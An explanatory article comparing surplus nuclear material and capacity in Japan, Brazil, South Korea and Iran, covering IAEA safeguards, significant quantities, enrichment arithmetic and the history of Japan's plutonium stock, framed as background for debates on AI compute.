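# Why surplus nuclear capacity is read differently in allied and adversary states, and what that implies for AI compute

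## What is surplus nuclear capacity, and how alike are the four cases?

Surplus nuclear capacity is nuclear material, or the capacity to produce it, beyond what a state's declared civilian use requires. The term matters most for states without nuclear weapons, because the materials and plants that fuel a power station can also supply a bomb. Four such states recur in the debate. Japan holds tonnes of separated plutonium, chemically extracted from spent reactor fuel. Brazil runs a uranium enrichment plant. South Korea has long sought US consent for plants of its own, and Iran has enriched uranium most of the way to weapon grade. Western governments have largely accepted what Japan and Brazil do, held South Korea back without punishing it, and met Iran's programme with sanctions and war. Governments now face a similar question over AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to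 train and run AI systems, which serve both civilian and military ends.

People who call this treatment a double standard usually assume that the four states have similar surplus nuclear capacity. Published figures and some arithmetic are enough to check most of that assumption.

### Two routes to weapon material

A nuclear explosive needs a core of highly enriched uranium or of plutonium, and each has its own industrial route.

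Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to about 3 to 5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. In a modern plant, operators convert uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas and feed it into fast-spinning centrifuges, which drive the heavier molecules outwards. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, where each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapon material if operators re-pipe the cascades or run the product through them again.

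Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. It leaves the reactor in intensely radioactive spent fuel, and nobody can use it in a weapon in that form. Reprocessing is the chemical treatment that recovers it. Plants usually dissolve the spent fuel in acid, separate the plutonium and uranium from the waste, and turn the plutonium into an oxide powder. Mixing this powder with uranium oxide makes mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for power reactors. Pyroprocessing, which South Korea has studied jointly with the United States, separates the spent fuel in molten salt and recovers the plutonium mixed with other elements.

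Observers of a uranium enrichment programme watch the enrichment plant, because without one a stock of reactor-grade uranium is still far from a weapon. With plutonium, the stock itself is the worry, even if the reprocessing plant never runs again, because the hard industrial step is over once the plutonium has been separated from the spent fuel.

### What the treaty allows

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All its other members promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to accept safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity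 with the ban on weapons. According to a working paper on the treaty published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the benefits of the technology belong to states that pursue a peaceful programme in good faith and within their international obligations.

Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and states disagree about whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy covers them. The treaty does not limit the amount or grade of plutonium or enriched uranium a state may hold, or how long the state may keep it. A member can accumulate a thousand times the amount needed for a weapon and still comply with the text, so long as it declares the material and keeps it out of weapons.

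The NPT alone does not set an amount above which a stock is excessive. Where limits exist, they come from other sources. Davenport (2025) explains in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* that South Korea's 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States limits any enrichment to 20% and requires a joint commission to first find a mutually acceptable option. United Nations Security Council resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment altogether. Japan's own policy bars it from holding plutonium without a specific purpose.

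### What inspection can and cannot establish

People often confuse three layers of assurance in public argument. The basic one is the comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under this agreement, the IAEA applies safeguards to all material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, solely to verify that none of it goes into nuclear explosives, according to the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Inspectors compare the operator's books with their own measurements, seal containers, review camera records and check buildings against their declared designs. These checks can show with fair confidence that declared material is still where it should be, but they are much less able to detect material that a state never declared.

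Iraq and North Korea exposed that gap in the early 1990s. In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model for an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It lets them look for hidden activity as well as count what the state has shown them.

For a state with both agreements in force, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. Under the glossary's conditions, the agency must find no sign of diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) puts the number of states with the broader conclusion at 75 for 2025, with another 63 still under evaluation. The agency cannot draw this conclusion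 for a state without the protocol, regardless of the state's conduct. For the 31 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that declared material had remained in peaceful activities.

Even the broader conclusion does not assess what a state intends to do or whether it needs the nuclear material it holds, and foreign governments care about both. It covers a past year and does not forecast what the state will do. The agency also maps the plausible technical routes by which each state could acquire material for a weapon, but according to the glossary, this analysis does not judge whether the state intends to follow any of them. A state can receive the broader conclusion every year while holding far more plutonium than its reactors will use for decades.

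A state's technical capability does, however, affect how closely the IAEA inspects it. The agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts estimate the time a state would need to complete each route, and class it as near-term (two years or less), medium-term (two to five years) or long-term (five years or more). Short routes that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing get the most inspection. The agency holds that this lets it differentiate between states "without discrimination", because the inputs are a state's technical capabilities, its type of agreement and the safeguards conclusion it has earned. Alliances are not among the inputs, so the IAEA's treatment of the four cases is a useful baseline for comparing how governments react to them.

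### The four holdings side by side

The table lists what each state has. "Conversion time" is the IAEA's estimate of how long it takes to turn a given form of material into finished metal components for a weapon.

| | Japan | Brazil | South Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material held | 44.4 t of separated plutonium (end of 2025) | Low-enriched uranium from a plant of about 50,000 SWU a year | Plutonium inside spent fuel; no commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant | 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg at up to 60% (June 2025) |
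| Grade | About 67% fissile isotopes (stock in Japan) | About 4% uranium-235 | Unseparated | Up to 60% uranium-235 for the most sensitive part |
| Significant quantities | About 5,550, of which 1,240 in Japan | No weapon-usable stock | None separated | About 10.6 in the 60% material |
| Place of storage | 9.9 t in Japan, 21.7 t in the UK, 12.8 t in France | Resende | Reactor sites | Partly in tunnels at Isfahan before the attacks; now unverified |
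| Civilian use | MOX fuel for power reactors | Fuel for the Angra reactors | Waste management; fuel for exported reactors | Power reactors use 3 to 5%, the Tehran Research Reactor 20% |
| Inspection status | Additional Protocol; broader conclusion for 2025 | Comprehensive safeguards; no Additional Protocol | Comprehensive safeguards; Additional Protocol | Protocol not applied; no access to most sites |
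| Remaining steps to a weapon | Separate plutonium from MOX, make metal, build the device | Enrich from about 4% to 90%, make metal, build the device | Build a plant, reprocess, make metal, build the device | Enrich further if wanted, make metal, build the device |
| IAEA conversion time | 1 to 3 weeks | 3 to 12 months | 1 to 3 months, given a reprocessing plant | 1 to 3 weeks |

The Japanese figures come from the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), which gives more detail than the international reporting guidelines ask for. A significant quantity, the unit in the table's third row, is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot exclude the making of one nuclear explosive: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Japan's 44,400 kg of plutonium therefore equals 5,550 significant quantities. But 34.5 t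 of it is in Britain and France, nuclear-weapon states whose companies separated it under contract, and Japan's government could not obtain it without their cooperation. Any sudden move by Tokyo would have to rely on the 9,911 kg held in Japan, or about 1,240 significant quantities.

That is still a very large amount, and Japan is the only state without nuclear weapons that reports tonnes of civil plutonium. The Cabinet Office's compilation of reported civil stocks gives figures for the end of 2024. Among states with nuclear weapons, Britain held 140.9 t, France 113.7 t, Russia 66.1 t and the United States 49.4 t. Among those without, Germany reported none, Switzerland less than 2 kg, and Belgium less than 50 kg in any category.

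About 7 t of the separated plutonium in Japan is in powders and similar forms at the reprocessing and fuel plants, and most of the rest is in fresh fuel. Japan also has about 201 t of plutonium in spent fuel, more than four times its separated stock, but this hardly features in arguments about surplus because nobody can use it without reprocessing. All of South Korea's plutonium is in spent fuel. Treating it as equivalent to Japan's powder ignores reprocessing, the step that worries specialists most.

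For Iran, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% as of 13 June 2025, when Israel's attacks began; inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The estimated stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 times the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as one significant quantity in highly enriched uranium. The agency had also counted 184 kg at up to 20%, just over 6,000 kg at up to 5% and about 2,400 kg at up to 2%, all as uranium hexafluoride. These add at most about six more significant quantities by the IAEA's thresholds, which rise to 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. No outside body knows where any of this uranium is today. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) described an IAEA report of November 2026 in which the agency still could not rule out that Iran had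 diverted material.

On the IAEA glossary's scale of conversion times, Japan's mixed oxide and Iran's 60% uranium fall into the same band, one to three weeks. This is the strongest reason to call the cases alike. But the estimates assume that the state has already built and tested all the conversion and manufacturing facilities and has the non-nuclear parts of the device ready, so they do not show that Japan or Iran could have a weapon in three weeks.

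Japan's plutonium and Iran's uranium also differ in grade. About two thirds of Japan's domestic plutonium is the fissile isotopes plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, whereas weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90% plutonium-239. Japan's mix makes a weapon harder to design but not impossible, and the IAEA applies the same 8 kg threshold to practically any plutonium from a power reactor. Iran's uranium is enriched to less than the 90% usual in weapons, but the IAEA classes all uranium enriched to 20% or more as direct-use material. Either country might cite the lower grade in its own defence, but IAEA safeguards make no allowance for it in either case.

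Brazil has a safeguards agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine accounting agency. A status list reproduced alongside the *Joint Statement of the Iranian FM and the AEO of Iran* (2025) includes Brazil among 33 states that had not signed an Additional Protocol. Brazil is therefore legally required to accept less inspection than Japan or South Korea, and the IAEA cannot give it the broader conclusion. But it is far more open to inspection in practice than Iran, because inspectors still reach the material it has declared.

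### Why a significant quantity is not a bomb

The IAEA chose the table's unit to set how often inspectors must visit, so that a state cannot remove that much material between visits. The totals of 1,240 for Japan and ten or eleven for Iran are therefore not warhead counts. The 8 kg and 25 kg figures include an allowance for losses in conversion and manufacture, and the glossary states that they should not be confused with critical masses.

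A competent designer could build a weapon with much less than one significant quantity. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) argues against reading the unit as either the approximate content of one weapon or the minimum needed for one, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, to cut the thresholds for weapon-usable material by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg of plutonium or 3 kg of uranium-235. The plutonium in Japan comes to about 2,500 units at 4 kg each or about 9,900 at 1 kg, and Iran's 60% enriched uranium comes to about 85 units at 3 kg of uranium-235 each.

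The official figure remains unchanged partly because of cost. Moore notes that halving the plutonium threshold would require inspections about twice as often, from an agency that is chronically short of money. The unit still works for comparing stocks, since changing a threshold scales every holding of that material equally. But it cannot support a claim that a state is a certain number of bombs away from any given point, and it does not measure how many weapons a state could design, assemble and deliver.

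The gap between Japan's and Iran's stocks may matter less politically than its size suggests. Ten significant quantities would be enough for a small arsenal, and a neighbour's fear does not rise in proportion when the stock is a hundred times larger.

### The problem of scale

Brazil has no weapon-usable stock in the table, so any worry about it has to concern capacity. The measure of that is the separative work unit (SWU), the effort needed to enrich uranium. If a plant turns a mass F of feed into a mass P of enriched product and a mass T of depleted leftovers, known as tails, the separative work is

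P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in product, tails and feed.

One significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which corresponds to 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing it from natural uranium, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the tails, takes about 6,060 kg of feed and 5,360 separative work units (SWU). Enriching the feed to 4% takes about 3,550 SWU, two thirds of the total. The plant has done 90% of the work by the time the uranium reaches 20%, and about 98% by 60%. The early stages take most of the work because that is when there is the most uranium-238 to remove. The 6,060 kg of natural uranium shrinks to 673 kg at 4%, 126 kg at 20%, 42 kg at 60% and finally 28 kg at 90%.

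That is why a stock of ordinary reactor fuel gives a state a head start, and why Iran's 60% uranium is so close to weapon grade. Enriching enough of it to 90% to make one significant quantity takes between 60 and 130 SWU, depending on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the tails.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2022), in *Tenth centrifuge cascade is added at the Resende plant*, estimated the capacity of Brazil's Resende plant at about 50,000 SWU a year once the tenth cascade had started. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Brazil* states that these ten cascades can meet about 70% of the annual reload of Angra 1, the smaller of the country's two working reactors. Angra 1 therefore needs about 71,000 SWU a year. Angra 2 is roughly twice as large, at 1,275 megawatts against 609. If its needs are proportional to its size, the two reactors together need about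 220,000 SWU a year, and Resende can supply a little under a quarter of that.

World Nuclear News, in *Brazil increases uranium enrichment capacity*, reported an older plan for a first stage of 115,000 SWU that would meet 60% of the needs of both reactors, which implies that together they need about 190,000 SWU. The Rio Times, in *Brazil's Push for Uranium Enrichment*, gives a lower share for the existing plant, about 40% of Angra 1's needs. With a capacity of 50,000 SWU, this would mean the smaller reactor needs 125,000 SWU a year, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The 40% figure may reflect actual output or an earlier count of cascades. Either way, the plant supplies much less than Brazil's reactors use, and Brazil still buys most of its enrichment abroad.

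By the plain definition, then, Brazil has no surplus. Yet its 50,000 SWU a year could instead produce about nine significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), published in *Science* as Resende was about to open, assumed a leaner weapon design that needs about 3,500 SWU per device. At that rate, the present plant could supply about fourteen devices a year. A single cascade at Resende, rated at 5,000 to 6,000 SWU, could produce either roughly one significant quantity a year or 7 to 8% of the fuel for one small reactor.

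These ideal figures ignore the time needed to re-pipe cascades, the losses along the way, and the good chance that inspectors would notice. Refining them would not close the gap, because a power reactor consumes tonnes of low-enriched uranium every year, while a weapon takes a few tens of kilograms at high enrichment. A plant far too small to be useful to an electricity company can therefore be large enough for a weapons programme. This means that comparing capacity with reactor demand does little to distinguish civilian plants from military ones. A small plant invites suspicion because it looks economically pointless, even though a larger plant that looks commercially sensible could make more weapon material.

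Capacity can be called "surplus" only relative to a named use. The remaining questions are what the state says the capacity is for, and then whether the plant fits that account. Each of the four cases shows a different way that naming the use can go wrong.

Whether an observer counts Japan's 44.4 t of separated plutonium as surplus depends on how quickly they believe power reactors will use it as MOX fuel, its stated purpose. In 2025 no reactor began burning any of it and the reprocessing plants recovered no more, while about 1.3 t came back from France as finished fuel. Measured against that year's consumption, the whole stock was surplus. It would last about 35 years if reactors took in one such delivery a year, but would look like a working inventory if they took in several.

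Whether Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende is surplus depends on what counts as a need. Brazil's reactors can run on fuel enriched abroad, and mostly do, so on a strict view it needs no plant of its own. Its planners, however, want independence from foreign suppliers. World Nuclear News, in *INB and Amazul sign contract for next Resende phase*, reported that the state nuclear company expects to meet all the demand of Angra 1 and Angra 2 by 2033, and that of the unfinished Angra 3 by 2037. Security of supply is an ordinary reason to build a plant, but any state can give that reason. Enrichment also has a military use in Brazil. The navy, which developed Resende's centrifuges and leases them to the civilian company, has a submarine programme whose fuel is to stay below 20% enrichment.

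South Korea has large civilian needs but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. According to Davenport, Seoul argues that reprocessing would help it manage its spent fuel, and that enrichment would let it offer fuel with the reactors it sells abroad. Because this capacity does not yet exist, critics have to judge it by what it might become.

Iran's 60% enriched uranium is the only holding whose grade, rather than quantity, doesn't suit the reactors it might fuel. Power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and the Tehran Research Reactor uses 20%. For Iran's larger stock of low-enriched uranium, the question is the more ordinary one of how much it holds and how soon its reactors would use it. That is similar to the question about Japan.

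### Which cases are close enough to compare

As the table shows, the four cases differ in route, grade, location and inspection, and in how many steps remain before a weapon. Some pairs are still similar enough that a difference in how they are treated needs explaining.

The closest pair is Brazil and Iran in the mid-2000s. Both were NPT members building centrifuge plants, and both said they wanted only low-enriched fuel. Brazil was in a dispute with the IAEA over screens around its centrifuges. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* found no legal basis in the treaty for treating the two countries differently. The cases grew less alike as Iran enriched uranium to higher levels, and the resemblance is now weak because Iran is the only NPT state without nuclear weapons to have produced uranium enriched to 60%, and most of its sites are closed to inspectors.

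Japan and South Korea are both American allies with many power reactors. Both accept the Additional Protocol, and both have agreements that give the United States consent rights over the reprocessing of fuel it supplied. Japan has reprocessing plants and separated plutonium, while South Korea has neither. Comparing them can therefore help examine why one ally received permission to reprocess and the other did not, rather than how similar holdings are judged.

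Comparing Japan with Iran, as critics most often do, supports a narrower conclusion than they tend to draw. Japan has more than a hundred times as many significant quantities on its own soil as Iran, in a form the IAEA considers equally close to finished weapon components, so neither quantity nor closeness to a weapon can explain why Iran's stock causes more alarm. But the two countries also differ in civilian use, inspection, past conduct and alliances, and comparing them cannot show which of these differences accounts for the greater alarm. A cleaner test is to compare how different observers view the same material, such as how Washington and Beijing view Japan's plutonium.

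## Why has the United States accepted Japan's plutonium?

The United States has never been fully comfortable with Japan's plutonium. In 1977 American officials tried to stop Japan from separating it, but in 1988 they gave thirty years of advance permission. By the 2010s they were pressing for a smaller stock. The permission is easier to understand in light of how Japan came to own 44.4 t of plutonium that its reactors were not ready to burn.

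### How the stock built up

Japan has almost no oil, gas or uranium. Its first long-term nuclear plan, in 1956, already aimed at fast breeder reactors, which burn plutonium while turning uranium-238 into more of it. Planners expected plutonium to be scarce, so they wanted to start extracting it early. Japan built a modest reprocessing plant at Tokai, but it could not keep up with the spent fuel from a growing number of reactors. The power companies therefore signed contracts with British Nuclear Fuels and the French company Cogema, mostly in the 1970s, and shipped about 7,000 t of spent fuel to Europe over the following decades. The plutonium remained Japanese property. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, the plan is still to make it into MOX fuel in Europe for use in Japan.

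Japan never built the commercial breeder reactors it had planned. Monju, a 280-megawatt prototype, started up in 1994, and in December 1995 it leaked sodium coolant, which caught fire. The operator concealed video footage of the damage, and the reactor stayed shut until 2010. Three months after the restart, a refuelling device fell into the reactor vessel. The government gave up on Monju in 2016, after it had run for about 250 days in total. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy 2025* (2026) gives 2050 as the start date for a demonstration fast reactor, more than half a century after British and French plants began separating Japanese plutonium in bulk.

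That left ordinary power reactors, which can run partly on MOX fuel. In 1997 the power companies planned to use it in 16 to 18 reactors by 2010. Two years later, British Nuclear Fuels admitted that its staff had falsified quality checks on MOX fuel for the Takahama power station, and local support for the programme collapsed. The first reactor began burning MOX only in late 2009. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Britain closed its MOX factory at Sellafield the same year, because the Japanese orders it depended on had become too uncertain. Nearly half of Japan's plutonium is in Britain, and no factory there can now turn it into fuel.

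Fifteen reactors were operating in Japan at the end of March 2026. Only four of them use MOX fuel, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), the government body that reviews the industry's plutonium plans. Those four don't load it every year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* records no plutonium consumption that year, and the Cabinet Office's figures for 2025 also show none. Matsukubo, in *Reference Material*, calculates that the stock shrank by 45 kg in 2024, mainly because plutonium decayed and some that was stuck in waste was written off.

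### The plant that would add to it

Tokai no longer reprocesses fuel. The Japan Times (2018) reported that the plant's operator decided in 2014 to scrap it because meeting the safety rules adopted after Fukushima was too hard. Tokai's much larger successor is at Rokkasho, in Aomori prefecture, where Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited began construction in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports 27 postponements since then. The current deadline is the end of March 2027, and Aomori's governor has said that the company will miss it.

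He is probably right. In June 2026 the company finished explaining its detailed design to the safety regulator. Kansai Electric Power's *使用済燃料対策ロードマップの進捗状況に関する福井県へのご報告* (2026) allowed another three to four months to prepare the amended application and kept the same completion date. On 7 September the regulator's reviewers still wanted more explanation of that application, the inspections and a test run before completion, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026). The company also wants to declare the plant complete before proving that the furnace that turns its liquid waste into glass works, and the regulator has not said whether it will allow this.

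Rokkasho's plutonium output is due to rise gradually after the plant is completed. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) gives the operator's schedule, which uses fiscal years starting in April. The plant is due to separate 0.6 t of plutonium from 70 t of spent fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027, rising to 3.2 t a year from 400 t of fuel in fiscal 2030. At that rate, each tonne of spent fuel yields about 8 kg of plutonium, or one significant quantity. The plant's maximum capacity, according to Nuclear Engineering International, is 800 t of fuel a year, twice the rate planned for fiscal 2030.

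The Commission's own forecast, in tonnes of plutonium, shows what happens if Rokkasho keeps to this schedule:

| Fiscal year | Used in reactors | Recovered at Rokkasho (maximum) | Total stock at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 44.4 |
| 2026 | 0.7 | 0 | 43.7 |
| 2027 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 43.6 |
| 2028 | 0 | 1.4 | 45.0 |

The Commission calls the increase temporary, because it takes about four years to turn newly recovered plutonium into fuel and deliver it to a power station. But reactors would use less than 0.5 t a year on average from 2026 to 2028, and Rokkasho is due to recover 3.2 t a year soon afterwards. Consumption would have to grow about sevenfold to stop the stock from growing. The power companies say they will use MOX in at least 12 reactors by fiscal 2030, if local communities agree. They missed an earlier target of 16 to 18 reactors by 2010, which is a reason to doubt the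 new one.

### Permission with conditions

The United States had a say in Japan's reprocessing because it had supplied or enriched most of the uranium in Japan's reactors. Under the two countries' 1968 nuclear agreement, Japan could reprocess American-supplied fuel only after both governments agreed that safeguards would be effective. This requirement became a serious obstacle in 1977, just as the Tokai plant was ready to start. India had tested a nuclear explosive three years earlier, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, and his officials asked other countries to hold back too.

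American officials did not expect Japan to build a bomb soon, but they worried that if a close ally could separate plutonium for reactors that did not yet exist, it would be hard to refuse the same to less trusted governments. Japan's Prime Minister, Fukuda Takeo, answered that a country without fuel of its own could not do without reprocessing. Some in Tokyo also resented that West European allies faced less pressure.

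In September 1977 the two sides reached a settlement that let Japan reprocess up to 99 t of spent fuel at Tokai over two years. In return, Japan put off building a plant to make pure plutonium oxide and agreed to study other methods. Japanese engineers then developed "co-conversion", in which operators mix the plutonium solution with uranium before turning it into powder, so that the plant's final product is roughly half uranium. Anyone who wanted to make a weapon from this powder would first have to separate the plutonium again, which would hinder a thief but pose little difficulty for a state with Japan's chemical industry.

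Washington extended the Tokai arrangement several times, and each extension made the next harder to refuse. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration changed the policy, announcing that it would not obstruct reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear power programmes where it saw no proliferation risk, which in practice meant Japan and Western Europe. Under the agreement that came into force in July 1988, Washington stopped judging each Japanese request separately. It consented in advance, for thirty years, to reprocessing at listed plants, shipments of spent fuel to Britain and France, and the return of the plutonium. Either government may suspend this consent in exceptional cases, to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to its own security.

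Many in Congress disliked the deal. Opponents such as Senator John Glenn, a principal author of the 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, argued that the law required the government to consider whether it would have timely warning of any diversion, and that nobody could judge this thirty years ahead. Supporters replied that Japan had an excellent record and that the new agreement gave Washington wider control over nuclear material than the old one did. They also doubted that a refusal would end Japanese reprocessing, and were certain it would damage relations with an ally. The Senate declined to block the agreement in March 1988.

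When the agreement's thirty-year term ended in July 2018, neither government asked to renegotiate, so the agreement continued. Either side can now end it with six months' notice, which makes Japan's position less secure. Japanese newspapers had reported that American officials wanted the plutonium stock reduced, and on 31 July, two weeks after the term ended, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission published a new policy. The commission promised to reduce the stock, keep it from rising above its 2018 level, and allow reprocessing only in line with demand for MOX fuel.

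The stock was then about 47.3 t. It fell by 2.9 t in the eight years to the end of 2025, and at that pace it would take some 120 years to clear. The 45.0 t forecast for 2028 would still be below the ceiling, even though the stock would be growing again. If the Commission strictly enforces the link to demand, it will have to keep Rokkasho well below its planned output, and its ability to do so is untested.

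Washington got a small part of Japan's plutonium removed more quickly. At the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit, Japan agreed to send back 331 kg of plutonium, less than 1% of its total, and about 200 kg of highly enriched uranium from a research facility at Tokai. Much of this material was weapon-grade, and American officials had made removing it a priority because it was attractive to thieves and easy to use in a weapon. The plutonium left by ship in 2016.

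### What Japan publishes

Japan has published its plutonium holdings every year since 1994, in far more detail than a national total. For 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office listed 1,283 kg in unused fuel at Kansai Electric, 213 kg at Chubu Electric and 205 kg at Tokyo Electric, among other holdings. It also disclosed a 3.2 kg difference between the recorded and measured amounts at the reprocessing plants. The power companies publish plans for using the plutonium, and the Commission reviews these each year.

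The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for Japan in 2004, and in June 2026 it drew the same conclusion for 2025. Outside observers can therefore check Japan's figures against an independent finding.

Critics find the reporting less open than it looks. Matsukubo notes that, starting with the figures for the end of 2022, the Commission began reporting the combined holdings of Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the state research body, and stopped giving details for each facility and process. He expects the figures to become more obscure once Rokkasho opens. The Commission also has complaints about the companies' plans, and in March 2026 it asked each company to show separately what it holds and uses at home and abroad.

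The larger weakness is in the policy of holding no plutonium "without specific purposes". In the 1990s Japanese officials spoke of holding no surplus plutonium. They later adopted the present wording, which is much easier to satisfy because a purpose does not need a date. Japan can truthfully say that every kilogram has a purpose even if it uses none of it for years. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has 3.9 t at its fuel plant in Tokai, and its plans for 2026 to 2028 list the amount to be used as "undecided" because its experimental reactor Joyo is still waiting for regulatory approval. The Commission nevertheless found the overall plan for 2026 reasonable.

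### Three lapses

Japan has also had three embarrassing episodes with plutonium figures. All three became public, and each time the IAEA and the United States accepted an innocent explanation.

In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up inside the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai. The plant worked largely by remote control, and fine powder had settled on the inner surfaces of its sealed glove boxes. The operator and the IAEA said the plutonium was not missing, because it was still inside the plant and inspectors had estimated the amount with radiation detectors. Paul Leventhal of the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group, objected that such estimates were too rough to rule out a theft. The arithmetic supports his objection, because an error of only 12% on 70 kg is more than 8 kg, or one significant quantity. The operator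 spent about two years dismantling and cleaning the equipment and reported that it had reduced the residue to less than 10 kg, which largely confirmed the official explanation after the fact.

The discrepancy at the Tokai reprocessing plant was larger. In January 2003 the government reported that, over 25 years, the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than it should have from spent fuel containing about 6,890 kg, a shortfall of 3%, or almost 26 significant quantities. A few months later officials attributed 106 kg to liquid high-level waste, 12 kg to the discarded metal cladding of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. That is about 0.9% of the total, within the measurement error of around 1% that the IAEA expects at a reprocessing plant. Part of the gap may never have existed, because reactor operators had calculated the amount of plutonium in the spent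 fuel rather than measured it.

The figures therefore fit an innocent explanation well but cannot prove it, since 59 kg is still more than seven significant quantities. The problem will be greater at Rokkasho, where a 1% error on 3.2 t would be 32 kg a year. Because of this uncertainty, inspectors do not rely on the books alone. At Rokkasho they also have cameras, monitors on the process tanks and an on-site laboratory. The IAEA found no sign of diversion at Tokai and drew its first broader conclusion for Japan the following year.

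The third lapse, which the Kyodo news agency revealed in June 2014, was that Japan had left 640 kg of plutonium out of its annual reports to the IAEA for 2011 and 2012. The plutonium was in MOX fuel that Kyushu Electric had loaded into its Genkai 3 reactor in March 2011, during a maintenance shutdown. The reactor did not restart after the Fukushima accident, and the company removed the fuel, unused, two years later. Officials said they had counted fuel in a reactor core as already in use. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, said that Japan should have reported it. He had a good point, because fuel that has never been irradiated is as easy to reprocess as it was in storage.

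The omission affected only Japan's voluntary reports on its plutonium holdings. Japan had declared the fuel separately under its safeguards agreement, and inspectors knew where it was. Japan has since closed the loophole by adding fuel "loaded into a reactor core prior to use" to its form for the IAEA.

None of these episodes involved a secret site, and inspectors had access throughout, so even an observer with no alliance to protect would have good reason to judge them leniently. In the two Tokai cases, though, measurements alone could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb, so foreign governments relied on what they already believed about Japan.

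### By-product or hedge?

The politics of nuclear waste provide the best evidence that the plutonium stock is an industrial by-product. Aomori agreed to take spent fuel from the rest of the country as raw material for reprocessing. A 1998 memorandum with the prefecture and the village of Rokkasho requires Japan Nuclear Fuel to take steps, including removing the spent fuel, if reprocessing becomes seriously difficult. Jiji Press' *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* (2025) reports that 2,968 t is already there, in a pool built for about 3,000 t. Sending it back would quickly fill the pools at the power stations, and reactors with nowhere to put spent fuel have to shut down. In 2012 a government that wanted to phase out nuclear power kept the reprocessing policy after Rokkasho's village assembly threatened to insist on the fuel's removal.

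The Associated Press' *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026) reports that Japan is running out of storage for spent fuel and has no workable plan for permanent disposal. Even Matsukubo, a critic, writing about a project to send 400 t of spent fuel to France for "verification research", suspects the companies of trying to empty their pools and does not suggest a military motive.

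The Commission also defends reprocessing in its white paper, arguing that it makes Japan less dependent on a few foreign uranium suppliers, cuts the volume of high-level waste to about a quarter and, together with MOX fabrication, accounts for only about 5% of the cost of nuclear power. The plutonium stock would also be an odd military reserve, because most of it is in Europe, out of Tokyo's reach, and Japan gave up its best weapon material in 2016.

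But storage no longer fully explains the policy. Spent fuel can stay in air-cooled steel casks for decades without reprocessing. The white paper reports that a cask store opened at the Ikata power station in July 2025 and that the regulator has approved others. A government choosing afresh could store its spent fuel this way at lower cost. Institutional inertia may be enough to explain why Japan hasn't changed its policy, but there could also be another motive.

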